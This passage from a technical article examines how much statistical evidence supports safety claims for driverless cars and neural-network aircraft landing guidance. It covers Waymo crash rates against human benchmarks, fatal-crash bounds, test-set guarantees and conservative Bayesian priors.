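This left 159 crashes, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver. Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had about 900,000 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40), or 68% lower.

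The result depends on how the researchers sorted the crashes. They judged 308 of the 372 Waymo incidents without a human driver too minor to report. If they had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been 83% higher than the human rate. The two rates would be equal if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308. To check their judgments, they looked for signs of police involvement in the reports and found them in 68% of the cases they had judged reportable and 16% of those they had judged too minor. If 16% of the 308 dismissed Waymo crashes belonged in the count, Waymo's rate would still be about 44% lower than the human rate.

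Austin was the only city where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers, at 3.60 crashes per million miles against 3.48. The paper gives the difference as 3%, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives it as 4%. But Waymo's Austin rate comes from only two crashes in 555,000 miles, and an exact interval for the ratio puts its true rate anywhere from about 0.12 to 3.7 times the human rate. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark. Injury crashes are a different measure from all police-reportable crashes, but the later result gives no sign of a special problem in the city.

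The choice of benchmark matters a great deal in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' human rate for the area is about 1.28. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only part of this fivefold gap. Teoh and colleagues used a region that includes Oakland and other nearby areas, while Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's narrow intervals therefore greatly understate the uncertainty about the size of the reduction. The direction is more certain, since Waymo's own rate of injury crashes across all locations, 0.67 per million miles, is about 55% below the human rate that Teoh and colleagues found.

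Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with people on board. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash. It adds that its airbags inflate whether or not the car is occupied, and that crashes in which an airbag inflated fell by about as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good reason to think empty cars explain only a small part of the reduction.

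### Fatal crashes

Press accounts and crash reports describe two fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars through June 2026. The first happened in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. A passenger in one of the other vehicles died. Shaban of NBC Bay Area reported that federal records showed no earlier fatal U.S. crash involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

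The second happened in Tempe, near Phoenix, on 14 September 2025. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Waymo's account, in which the car was slowing for a right turn and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit it from behind. The rider fell into the road. According to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025), another car then struck the rider and drove off, and police searched for its driver.

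Waymo's own data suggest that there were no other fatal crashes. Its rates imply two crashes with serious injury or death in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes another serious crash in San Francisco, in which an oncoming car pushed an SUV into a stopped Waymo and one person was badly hurt. That crash and the two fatal ones would account for all three. The count could still rise, because Waymo includes a crash in this category only after it obtains the police report.

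To turn so few events into a bound, statisticians use the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of events when they are rare and independent. If the expected number is μ, the probability of exactly k events is e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!. The upper 95% bound on μ then follows as in the exact binomial method. For two crashes the equation is

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2) = 0.05

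which gives μ ≈ 6.30. Dividing by 271 million miles gives an upper bound of 2.32 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

This bound needs a benchmark in the same unit. Kalra and Paddock's 1.09 is a rate of deaths, which counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash. If two cars collide and one person dies, that counts as one death but two vehicle involvements in a fatal crash. Teoh and colleagues' human data contain 4,895 such involvements in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect Waymo's cars to have been in about six fatal crashes. The last column below gives the chance of seeing as few as Waymo had at the human rate.

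| Fatal crashes in 271 million miles | Upper 95% bound per 100 million miles | Chance of this many or fewer at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 2.32 | 6% |
| 3 | 2.86 | 15% |

With two crashes, the bound is just above the human rate. The record therefore suggests that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes, but with slightly less than 95% confidence. The benchmark is also rough, because it covers earlier years and a different mix of cities. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw a statistical conclusion about fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately.

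Counting deaths gives weaker evidence. One person died in each crash, and a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would produce about three deaths over the same distance. A fleet with that rate would have two or fewer deaths about 43% of the time.

Another 15 million miles without a fatal crash would have brought the bound below 2.2, and Waymo drives that far in less than a month. But nobody should choose the end date after seeing the results, for the same reason that the drone's testers could not stop as soon as they found an effect. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). His death falls outside both the period and the five cities in Waymo's data. Including it would also require including the miles that Waymo has driven since June and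 in other cities.

### Involvement and fault

The Waymo is not blamed in any published account of the San Francisco and Tempe crashes. Counting only fatal crashes in which the Waymo was blamed would give a count of zero and a bound of 1.11 per 100 million miles, but the human benchmark would then have to leave out crashes that the human driver did not cause. If human drivers caused half of the fatal crashes they were in, their rate would fall to about 1.1. Waymo's bound would be about the same, so even a count of zero would barely settle whether Waymo's rate is lower. Comparing all fatal crashes that Waymos and human drivers were involved in avoids the need to assign blame in thousands of human crashes.

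Assigning fault is still useful for learning how the cars fail. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes with an injury or an inflated airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. The reviewers found only one in which a moving Waymo hit someone and might have been partly to blame, a collision with a child near a school in Santa Monica. Most of the Waymos' other possible mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long.

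In October 2025, for example, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not allowed to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison leaves out such crashes because nothing touched its car. The company points out that police records of human crashes also omit vehicles that were not hit. The comparison therefore treats both groups the same way, but it is fair only if Waymos cause these crashes no more often than human drivers do, and cars that tend to stop in awkward places might well cause more.

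### New software and new cities

A bound from test data applies to one version of a system, but Waymo pools the miles driven by every version since 2020. The company replies that most of the miles are recent, that splitting them by version would make each comparison less precise, and that each new version must pass a separate safety review before release. Waymo had recorded 170.7 million miles by December 2025, so 37% of the current total comes from the first half of 2026.

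Pooling data across versions can show whether Waymo's service has reduced crashes so far, but not whether the latest version is as good as the average one. For injury crashes, however, Waymo now drives enough to check each version separately. At its average rate, the fleet would have about seven injury crashes in 10 million miles, which it drives in less than three weeks. If analysts raised an alarm at 12 or more, they would have a false alarm about 4% of the time. They would detect a tripling of the crash rate about 98% of the time, but a 30% increase only about 17% of the time. This check can catch a very bad update within weeks, although only after people have been hurt, and 10 million miles would reveal almost nothing about fatal crashes.

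The mix of cities has also changed. Phoenix provided 56% of the miles in the IIHS study but 34% of Waymo's total by June 2026. Waymo weights the human benchmark to adjust for such shifts, but the weighting can't be used to predict how the cars will do in a place with different roads or weather. None of the five cities has much snow, and the comparison excludes freeways.

The best evidence that the results will carry over to other cities is that Waymo's injury crash rate is below its benchmark in all five cities, by between 65% (Los Angeles) and 90% (San Francisco). In Atlanta, one of its newer cities, the reduction is 87%, based on about seven injury crashes in 8.6 million miles. These results are encouraging, but Waymo chose the cities, so they are not a random sample of the places where it might operate.

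### Who counts the crashes and the miles

Waymo does its own analysis and has an obvious interest in the result. It points out that federal law requires the crash reports it relies on, that journals have reviewed its methods, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. Waymo's release notes (2025) also list changes that affect the data, such as new federal reporting rules in June 2025. Those rules raised the threshold for reporting minor property damage, so they should have little effect on the injury figures.

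The IIHS study is a stronger reply because outsiders classified the crashes and built a different benchmark. But they had to use Waymo's own mileage figures, and overstated mileage would make the crash rate look too low. To explain the result, Waymo would have to have reported about three times its true mileage, since 64 crashes would match the human rate only if the cars had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million.

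Other companies do not publish comparable mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate their crash rates. Tesla also removes most of the important information from its public crash reports, according to Understanding AI. Waymo's record is therefore not evidence about its competitors. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require companies to report mileage by month and place in a standard form. They also want the government to record crashes the same way it does in its other databases. They read hundreds of crash descriptions by hand, which will not be practical as fleets grow.

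### When a whole fleet fails

Cars in a driverless fleet share software, maps and communication links, so one fault can affect all of them at once, whereas human drivers make mistakes more or less independently. In February 2026, the Chinese service Apollo Go announced more than 118 million driverless miles. Early that April, its taxis stopped across the city of Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

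The Poisson calculation assumes that crashes are independent. A fault that causes 20 crashes in an hour breaks this assumption, and a record without such a fault can make future driving look safer than it will be. Waymo replies that its data include crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars, but those data cover only failures that have already happened.

The risk of a failure of the whole fleet is better measured per day of operation than per mile driven by each car, because a thousand cars driving at the same time share a single opportunity for a central fault. By the rule of three, 1,000 days without a mass failure support an upper bound of 0.3% per day, or about one a year. Adding cars raises the mileage without lowering this bound, and it increases the number of people a failure could hurt. An operator can limit the damage from a faulty update by installing it on a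 few cars first, but this does not protect against the failure of a server or network that every car depends on.

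## A neural network that guides a landing

Aviation regulators want evidence before a system enters service, whereas Waymo collected most of its evidence after it began to carry passengers. They also permit far fewer catastrophic failures per hour than the number of fatal crashes per hour in road traffic. Between 2019 and 2021, two regulators worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software, to study how a neural network might meet these demands. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean published two reports titled *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, in 2020 and 2021. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored a third study, which included test flights. The 2020 report and the FAA study both examined a system that uses a camera to guide an aircraft towards a runway.

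### From a camera image to a position

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the system and its tests. The camera takes six pictures a second. One neural network finds the runway in the picture, and the software cuts out a small square around it. A second network reduces this square to six numbers, such as the angle between the runway's edges. The software then uses geometry and the runway's width, taken from a database, to convert these numbers into the aircraft's position and orientation. A Kalman filter, a standard method for handling noisy measurements, combines each result with a prediction from the aircraft's recent movement. The system works in daylight and good visibility, between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles before the runway.

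On 31 March 2021, a Cessna flew 18 approaches in Florida with a prototype on board. The system performed well on most of them, including several to runways that were not in its training data. It briefly lost track of the runway on two approaches with deliberate sharp turns, because the onboard computer was too slow. On two others it detected parallel runways, could not identify the right one and gave no guidance. Between airports, it briefly misidentified a river with two bridges as a runway. Even 18 perfect approaches would have left an upper confidence bound of 15% on the failure probability, so although the flights could help engineers find problems to fix, there were too few to establish how safe the system was.

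### The required failure rate

How rare a failure must be depends on what it would do to the aircraft. Balduzzi and colleagues class undetected wrong guidance as "major" if the system only advises a pilot, who can see the runway, and as "catastrophic" if it steers an aircraft with no pilot, because the aircraft could fly into the ground. The table gives the usual limits for airliners and how much failure-free flying is needed to demonstrate each with the zero-failure bound.

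| Effect of the failure | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time for one aircraft flying without a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A hundred aircraft could fly the hours needed to test the "major" limit in four months, so a test of the advisory system is expensive but conceivable. No fleet could fly enough hours for the "catastrophic" limit before the system was obsolete. Even if testers skipped the cruise and flew only approaches, at a minute and a half each, three billion approaches would take one aircraft more than 8,000 years. The FAA has accepted a limit of one in a million for light single-engine aircraft like the Cessna, but testing to that limit would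 still take three million hours.

The problem is older than neural networks. In 1993 Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method could establish such rates for software. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers fix faults, also needed too much testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* recounts that Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year.

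A Bayesian calculation doesn't remove the difficulty. If every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, then after t hours without a failure the chance of surviving another s hours is

t / (t + s)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Stronger prior evidence would improve the odds, but someone has to justify it. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

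Regulators therefore do not ask developers to measure a failure rate for aircraft software. The main standard, DO-178C, gives no method for calculating one because "currently available methods did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Developers instead show that they followed a prescribed process, which is strictest for level A software, whose failure would be catastrophic. Balduzzi and colleagues assign the landing guidance to level C when it advises a pilot and to level A when it flies the aircraft. Much of the process consists of tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it. A trained network has no such code to inspect, so the studies looked for a statistical guarantee of its performance.

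### From error per image to failure per flight

A network's error rate per image does not by itself give its failure rate per flight. An approach at 70 knots produces about 500 images. If the network errs on one image in 1,000 and the errors are independent, about 39% of approaches will contain at least one error. If the errors are concentrated on a few approaches, the share could be as low as 0.1%. A single bad image does little harm because the filter smooths it out, so the danger comes from many bad images in a row.

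Balduzzi and colleagues calculate how often the system would lose a runway it was tracking. The software drops the runway after k consecutive misses. If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of such a run somewhere in N images is roughly

N × (1 − p) × pᵏ

For five minutes of flight, N is 1,800. If p = 0.1, the probability that the system loses the runway is 0.016 for k = 5 and 0.00000016 for k = 10. Waiting for five more misses, which takes less than a second of flight, seems to make the system 100,000 times more reliable.

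Most of that improvement comes from assuming independence. Consecutive images are almost identical, so whatever causes an error in one is likely to cause an error in the next. Balduzzi and colleagues measured this for the network that extracts the runway's geometry. Its errors had a correlation time of about three seconds, while ten images take less than two. At that correlation time, 18 consecutive images carry roughly as much information about the network's average error as one independent image.

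The detector's misses might be correlated over a similar period. Suppose it still misses 10% of images, but after one miss it misses the next image 90% of the time. Misses then come in runs that average ten images. In five minutes there would be about seven runs of ten or more. The probability that the system loses the runway at least once would rise from less than one in a million to nearly 100%, even though the error rate per image is unchanged.

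Correlation also makes the filter less effective. Averaging 12 independent errors over two seconds would reduce their typical size by about 70%, but errors that persist for three seconds shrink much less. To estimate the final error in position, Balduzzi and colleagues simulated approaches, drew random errors for each image and ran the filter on the result. This is a sensible way to assess the whole system without more flights, but they drew the errors independently, so the smooth flight paths in their results are probably too optimistic. They acknowledge this and recommend including the correlation in a full analysis.

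False runways raise the same difficulty. Random false detections rarely line up in several consecutive images, so the tracker removes most of them. But the false runways in the test flights were real objects, such as the river with its bridges, that stayed in view from one image to the next, so more images do not help the tracker reject them.

### Two networks and one camera

Engineers reach very low failure rates for physical parts by installing spares. If each of two pumps fails once in 10,000 flights and the failures are independent, both fail on the same flight once in 100 million flights. The same calculation applies to two neural networks only if their failures are also independent.

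The multiplication fails if some scenes are hard for both. Suppose that in 1% of scenes, such as those with low sun, each network fails 10% of the time, and that neither fails in any other scene. Each network's overall failure probability is 0.1%, so the product rule predicts that both will fail on one scene in a million. In fact both fail in 1% × 10% × 10% of scenes, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. This happens even though the networks fail independently of each other within each scene. If q is the failure probability in a given scene and p is its average over all scenes, then

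chance that both fail = p² + variance of q

The product rule is correct only if every scene is equally hard.

Conventional software has the same weakness. In an experiment in the 1980s, Knight and Leveson had 27 programs written separately to one specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Butler and Finelli considered such evidence in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* and argued that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the rates aviation requires. Showing directly that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours would again take three billion hours of testing.

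Daedalean's system runs an ensemble, a group of networks that process the same image, and treats disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. The networks have the same design but start training from different random values. They all depend on the same camera and database. On one of the Florida approaches, the database had a slightly wrong width for the runway, and the system underestimated its distance and height. A second network would not have exposed the error, because it would have used the same width.

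A monitor that uses different sensors is more promising, and Balduzzi and colleagues consider one necessary for flight without a pilot. Testers would still need evidence that it rarely misses dangerous errors. If guidance is dangerously wrong on one approach in 10,000, the monitor can miss at most one such error in 100,000 to keep undetected errors to no more than one in a billion approaches. Showing this with the zero-failure bound requires testing the monitor on about 300,000 dangerous errors and having it catch them all. Most of these errors would have to come from simulation, which may not reproduce the ones that occur in flight.

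### What a test set can guarantee

Statistical learning theory studies how well a model's performance on available data predicts its performance on new data. The difference between the two is the generalization gap. A typical result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is smaller than some margin ε.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest such bound. Take n independent images that played no part in training, and score each as right or wrong. If the network's true error rate is p and its observed rate is p̂, then

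P(p − p̂ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be 0.05. Solving for n with a margin of 0.1 percentage points gives

n = ln(1 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.001²) ≈ 1.5 million images

That is 500 times the 2,995 failure-free trials that support a limit of 0.1%. Hoeffding's inequality requires more because it holds for every possible error rate, including 50%, where the observed rate varies most. If testers know the error rate is about 1%, the usual approximation gives the same margin with about 27,000 images. The inequality is useful when testers don't want to assume anything about the error rate, but it requires far more images than necessary for a network that rarely errs.

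The margin also shrinks slowly as testers add images. Halving it takes four times as many, so a margin of one in a billion would take 1.5 billion billion images. Choosing among models adds less to the requirement. If testers try 20 networks on the same images and keep the best, they must replace ln(1 / 0.05) with ln(20 / 0.05), which doubles the requirement to three million images. They can make this correction only if the developers record how many networks they tried.

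Independence is again the hardest condition to meet. At six images a second, a camera collects 1.5 million images in about 69 hours. If errors persist for three seconds, the testers need about 1,250 hours of approaches to get the same amount of information. They may need even more, because all images from one approach show the same runway in much the same light.

Balduzzi and colleagues calculated a different bound, on the average size and spread of the network's errors. They assumed a test set of a million images, which they estimated would take 46 hours of flight to collect and 20 people six weeks to label. They measured each error relative to the uncertainty the network had predicted for it. In these units, their margin for the average error was about 0.03. If only one image in 18 counts as independent, the margin grows to about 0.12.

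The calculation was an illustration and leaves out much of what matters for safety. It used results from images the developers had used to choose their model, and assumed the network would do equally well on a million new images. It also left out one runway on which the network made consistent errors, probably because there was too little training data. A guarantee calculated without that runway does not cover similar runways, which aircraft will encounter in service.

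The bound also assumes that errors follow a normal distribution. Under that distribution, an error of more than six standard deviations in a given direction has a probability of about one in a billion. But Balduzzi and colleagues found that the data departed most from the normal distribution among the largest errors. These errors could cause a crash, and a million images are too few to estimate how often the rarest of them occur.

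### Bounds from training data alone

Developers would need to fly much less if they could derive a guarantee from the images they used for training. This is difficult because training selects one network from an enormous number of possible ones, some of which would fit the training images by memorizing them. A bound that covers every network the training could have produced must allow for the worst case.

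The same arithmetic as for 20 networks shows the scale of the problem. With H possible networks, the margin is

ε = √[(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, can take 2 to the power of 32 million forms, so ln H is about 22 million. With a million training images, ε is about 3.3, or 330 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the bound is true but doesn't narrow the range of possible error rates. Researchers call such bounds vacuous. The developers would need about 11 trillion images to reach a margin of 0.1 percentage points.

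Real networks generalize much better than this, apparently because training tends to find networks simpler than their parameter count suggests, and newer bounds make use of that simplicity. If developers can compress the trained network to 100,000 bits with a code they fixed in advance, ln H falls to about 69,000 and the margin to 19 percentage points. That margin is no longer vacuous, but it is still too wide to be useful for a landing. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Zhou and colleagues for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, in which the bound guaranteed an accuracy of just over 5% and the measured accuracy was 65%.

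Balduzzi and colleagues therefore recommend using separate test data for the performance guarantee. They would still calculate bounds from the training data, because developers can use those bounds to detect when a network is too complex for the number of images they have.

### What the studies concluded

The 2020 report established that using neural networks in safety-critical aircraft systems was technically feasible, according to Aviation Today (2021). Its main proposal was a "W-shaped" development process. In the usual V-shaped process, engineers break the requirements into parts, build the parts, and check each stage on the way back up to the complete aircraft. The W adds a second descent and ascent for the learned model. Developers first define the conditions the system will meet and collect separate data for training, model selection and testing. They train the network and test it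 on data it has not seen. Then they transfer it to the aircraft's computer, where simplified arithmetic may change its outputs, and test it again. Finally, they check that the data matched the requirements and that nobody used the test images for training.

EASA called the 2020 report a first major step towards defining "learning assurance", its term for this kind of evidence. The second report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, examined a system that spots other aircraft. It covered moving the network onto the aircraft's computer, methods for explaining a network's outputs, and monitors that detect images unlike the training data. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) reissued the report with an added appendix. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) continues the work on monitoring for landings.

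The FAA study was the first to apply the whole process to test flights, and it exposed gaps in the data. Balduzzi and colleagues divided the range of aircraft positions into 1,000 boxes and found training or validation images in about 700. Most of the empty boxes covered positions too dangerous to fly just to collect data, such as a steep approach far to one side. They also had too few images of bad weather, deserts and very wide runways. They concluded that the study contained all the elements of a complete safety assessment. Their conclusion is fair as a description of the method, but they did not produce a failure rate per flight, and no such rate would be reliable until their independence assumptions were removed.

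### Aviation rules for machine learning

European guidance has so far concentrated on AI that works with people. EASA's first guidance, in 2021, covered AI that assists a human. An updated paper, described in AIN's *EASA Addresses AI Implementation in Updated Concept Paper* (2024), added systems that share tasks with a human and again used Daedalean's landing system as an example. In November 2025 EASA opened a public consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. These cover assistance and human-AI teams, so they would apply to landing advice for a pilot but not to an aircraft that lands itself unsupervised. A second proposal, for particular fields of aviation, is to follow in 2026.

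A joint industry committee of SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe has been working on a common standard since 2019. In April 2021 it published a review of where existing standards do not fit machine learning. Balduzzi and colleagues expected the new standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, by the end of 2022, but the committee was still drafting it in 2025. Like DO-178C, the new standard is a process standard, which sets out the work developers must do and the evidence they must keep.

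The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (July 2026) concerns a system at level A, the most demanding level, which covers catastrophic failures. The paper applies "overarching properties", an alternative to following a fixed list of development steps. Developers argue that they have specified the right behaviour, that the system behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions, and that anything else in it does no unacceptable harm. Test results can support each argument, but for a learned model the second argument depends on how well the test images represent the approaches the aircraft will fly.

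## A driverless car with few test miles

When nobody can measure a failure rate, aviation regulators rely on evidence about how developers built the software. The developers of a driverless car also know much about it before its first mile on a public road, from simulations, code checks and experience with similar cars. A zero-failure test does not use this knowledge. A Bayesian prior can include it and so shorten the test, but someone must first express the knowledge as a probability.

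### Priors that look harmless

For each possible failure probability p, a Bayesian tester multiplies the prior weight by the chance that a system with that p would have produced the observed results, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. A run without failures is less likely when p is high, so it moves weight towards lower values of p.

A long test leaves almost no probability on bad systems under any reasonable prior, but after a short test the choice of prior can determine the conclusion. Suppose testers want to know whether a system fails less than 0.1% of the time and have no opinion beforehand. The table shows three priors they might choose and the probability each assigns to a failure rate below 0.1%.

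| Prior | Before the test | After 100 clean trials | After 3,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every failure probability from 0 to 100% | 0.1% | 10% | 95% |
| Jeffreys prior, a standard default with more weight near 0 and 100% | 2% | 35% | 99% |
| Equal weight for each power of ten from one in a million up to 1 | 50% | 79% | 99.8% |

After the same 100 trials, one tester would call the system probably good and another probably bad, even though all three priors look neutral. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, trace the problem to having to specify a complete prior. An assessor may have good grounds for one or two statements about a car, but a complete prior assigns a weight to every possible failure rate. People usually choose the remaining weights for mathematical convenience, and the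 conclusion depends on those choices when a test produces few or no failures.

### One belief and the worst prior that fits it

Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, a method that researchers had earlier applied to safety software in nuclear plants. The assessor states only one belief, that the failure probability is at most e with confidence t. Infinitely many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim under test, that the failure probability is at most p.

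To see which prior that is, imagine an opponent who can spread the probability in any way that respects the stated belief. The opponent must place a share t at or below e, and puts all of it exactly at e, where a good system is most likely to fail the test. The remaining 1 − t goes just above p, because the bad systems there are the most likely to pass. The opponent leaves nothing between e and p, since that would count in favour of the claim. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the failure probability is at most p is therefore at least

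t(1 − e)ⁿ / [t(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − t)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses, and wants 95% confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000. With t = 0.9, e = 0.0001 and p = 0.001, the formula gives

n = [ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(0.9/0.1)] / ln(0.9999/0.999) ≈ 830

Without any prior belief, the test would take 2,995 trials.

If 900 of 1,000 systems fail once in 10,000 uses and the other 100 fail once in 1,000, about 828 of the good systems and 44 of the bad ones will pass 830 trials without failure, so 95% of those that pass are good. The test removes only about half of the bad systems. A tester with no prior belief would have 56% confidence after the same 830 trials. Most of the final 95% comes from the prior belief that 90% of the systems are good, and the trials only raise the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1.

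The result is therefore very sensitive to t. The last column of the table below shows what an assessor could conclude from the 830 trials if the evidence justified a different t.

| Prior confidence t | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence | Confidence after 830 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 | 19% |
| 50% | 3,270 | 68% |
| 70% | 2,329 | 83% |
| 80% | 1,731 | 89% |
| 90% | 830 | 95% |
| 95% | 0 | 98% |

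An assessor whose prior confidence is below about 56% needs more trials than the ordinary zero-failure test requires, because the method counts the assessor's doubt as well as their belief. At 95%, the assessor needs no test because they have already assumed the conclusion it would support.

If e were 0.0005 instead of 0.0001, the test would take about 1,500 trials. No number of failure-free trials can support a claim that the failure rate is below e, because the opponent can assume that every good system fails at a rate of exactly e.

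The worst prior also depends on the claim being assessed. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a longer version of the 2019 study, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) took the prior that is worst for estimating the average failure rate and used it to calculate confidence that the rate is below a limit. The result was too optimistic. An assessor who chooses a prior because it looks pessimistic may make the same mistake, so each kind of claim needs its own proof of which prior is worst.

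### Results for road miles

Both studies apply the method to deaths per mile. The claim p is that a car is at least as safe as American drivers, and the developer aims for a car 100 times as safe. If the assessor's prior confidence that the developer has succeeded is 90%, 69 million miles without a death give 95% confidence in the claim, compared with 275 million in the RAND calculation. If it is only 10%, the requirement rises to 476 million.

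RAND's imaginary fleet of 100 cars would still need about three years to drive 69 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have a 47% chance of covering that distance without a death, so the claim again depends mainly on the prior evidence. The method is more practical for machines with looser safety targets. For example, the 830-trial calculation could apply to miles driven by a farm or factory vehicle that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles.

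After a single death, the fleet would need about 1.56 billion miles in total with the same 90% belief, whereas the RAND method requires 435 million. The requirement is so high because Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a death rate below one in a million billion miles, since even perfect software cannot prevent every burst tyre. This assumption made almost no difference while there were no deaths. Once there is a death, the worst case is that all the good cars have that lowest rate. Cars that safe would almost never kill anyone, so the death becomes strong evidence that the car is a bad one. If the lowest possible rate were one death in a thousand billion miles, the requirement would fall to about 920 million miles, but few people could defend either lower limit.

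With the original inputs, conservative inference gives almost no confidence that Waymo's cars, with two deaths in 271 million miles, match the human death rate. The ordinary calculation gives about 57% confidence. Conservative inference is therefore much better suited to a record with no failures than to one with a few.

### Is the prior confidence a guess?

One objection is that t is a guess, and that a developer who wants a short test will guess high. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing t on a safety subsystem that does not use machine learning, such as one that stops the car when an obstacle gets too close. Engineers can check such a simple system by conventional methods. The assessor would then estimate what fraction of similar systems, checked the same way, turned out to have no dangerous faults after long use, and lower that figure somewhat to allow for doubts about the data.

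To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of similar systems meet the target, the assessor would need records of 29 of them, all of which met it. If the target is one failure in 10,000 uses, each of the 29 must have completed about 30,000 uses without a failure. Such records may exist for a mass-produced brake controller, but are unlikely to exist for a new kind of car. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues called justifying sufficiently strong beliefs about driverless cars "an unsolved problem".

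A long list of repaired faults is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Developers could repair hundreds of these faults and barely change the failure rate.

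Defenders of the method reply that nobody can avoid the guess. A company that sends a car onto public roads must already believe that it is reasonably safe, and to use the formula, the company must state how strongly it believes this. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, add that established procedures can turn expert judgement into probabilities. Experts see the evidence, consider how surprised they would be by various failures, and record their reasons. Nuclear risk assessors have used such procedures where data were lacking. The procedures let others inspect how the experts arrived at a value of t, but do not establish that the value is correct. Salako and Muhammad also recommend repeating the calculation for every value of t that someone could reasonably defend, since the exact value is unimportant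 if the conclusion stays the same.

This is a good defence against the charge that the method hides its assumptions, but it doesn't make them true. In the example above, the conclusion also changes with the assumptions, because lowering t from 90% to 80% doubles the number of trials required. A regulator could reduce this problem by having independent experts set t before the test. If they disagree, the lowest value they can defend should determine the number of trials. Evidence used to justify t cannot be counted again in the test, so if 10,000 simulated trips helped to justify t, they cannot be among the n trials.

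### Bootstrapping

An easier question is whether a small fleet will get through its next few months without an accident. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much further a fleet can go at an acceptable risk. Each stage of operation completed safely then justifies a larger one. The idea also appears in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), which suggests that flight tests of a new aircraft type need only support confidence in its first six months of service, when few of the aircraft are flying.

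In the simplest version, the assessor states a prior probability that the software has no dangerous faults. If this is 90%, then after any period without an accident, the assessor can be 95% confident that the fleet will complete a further three times as much operation without one. With a prior probability of 92%, the multiple rises to five. With 82% it falls to one, and with 50% to a fifth.

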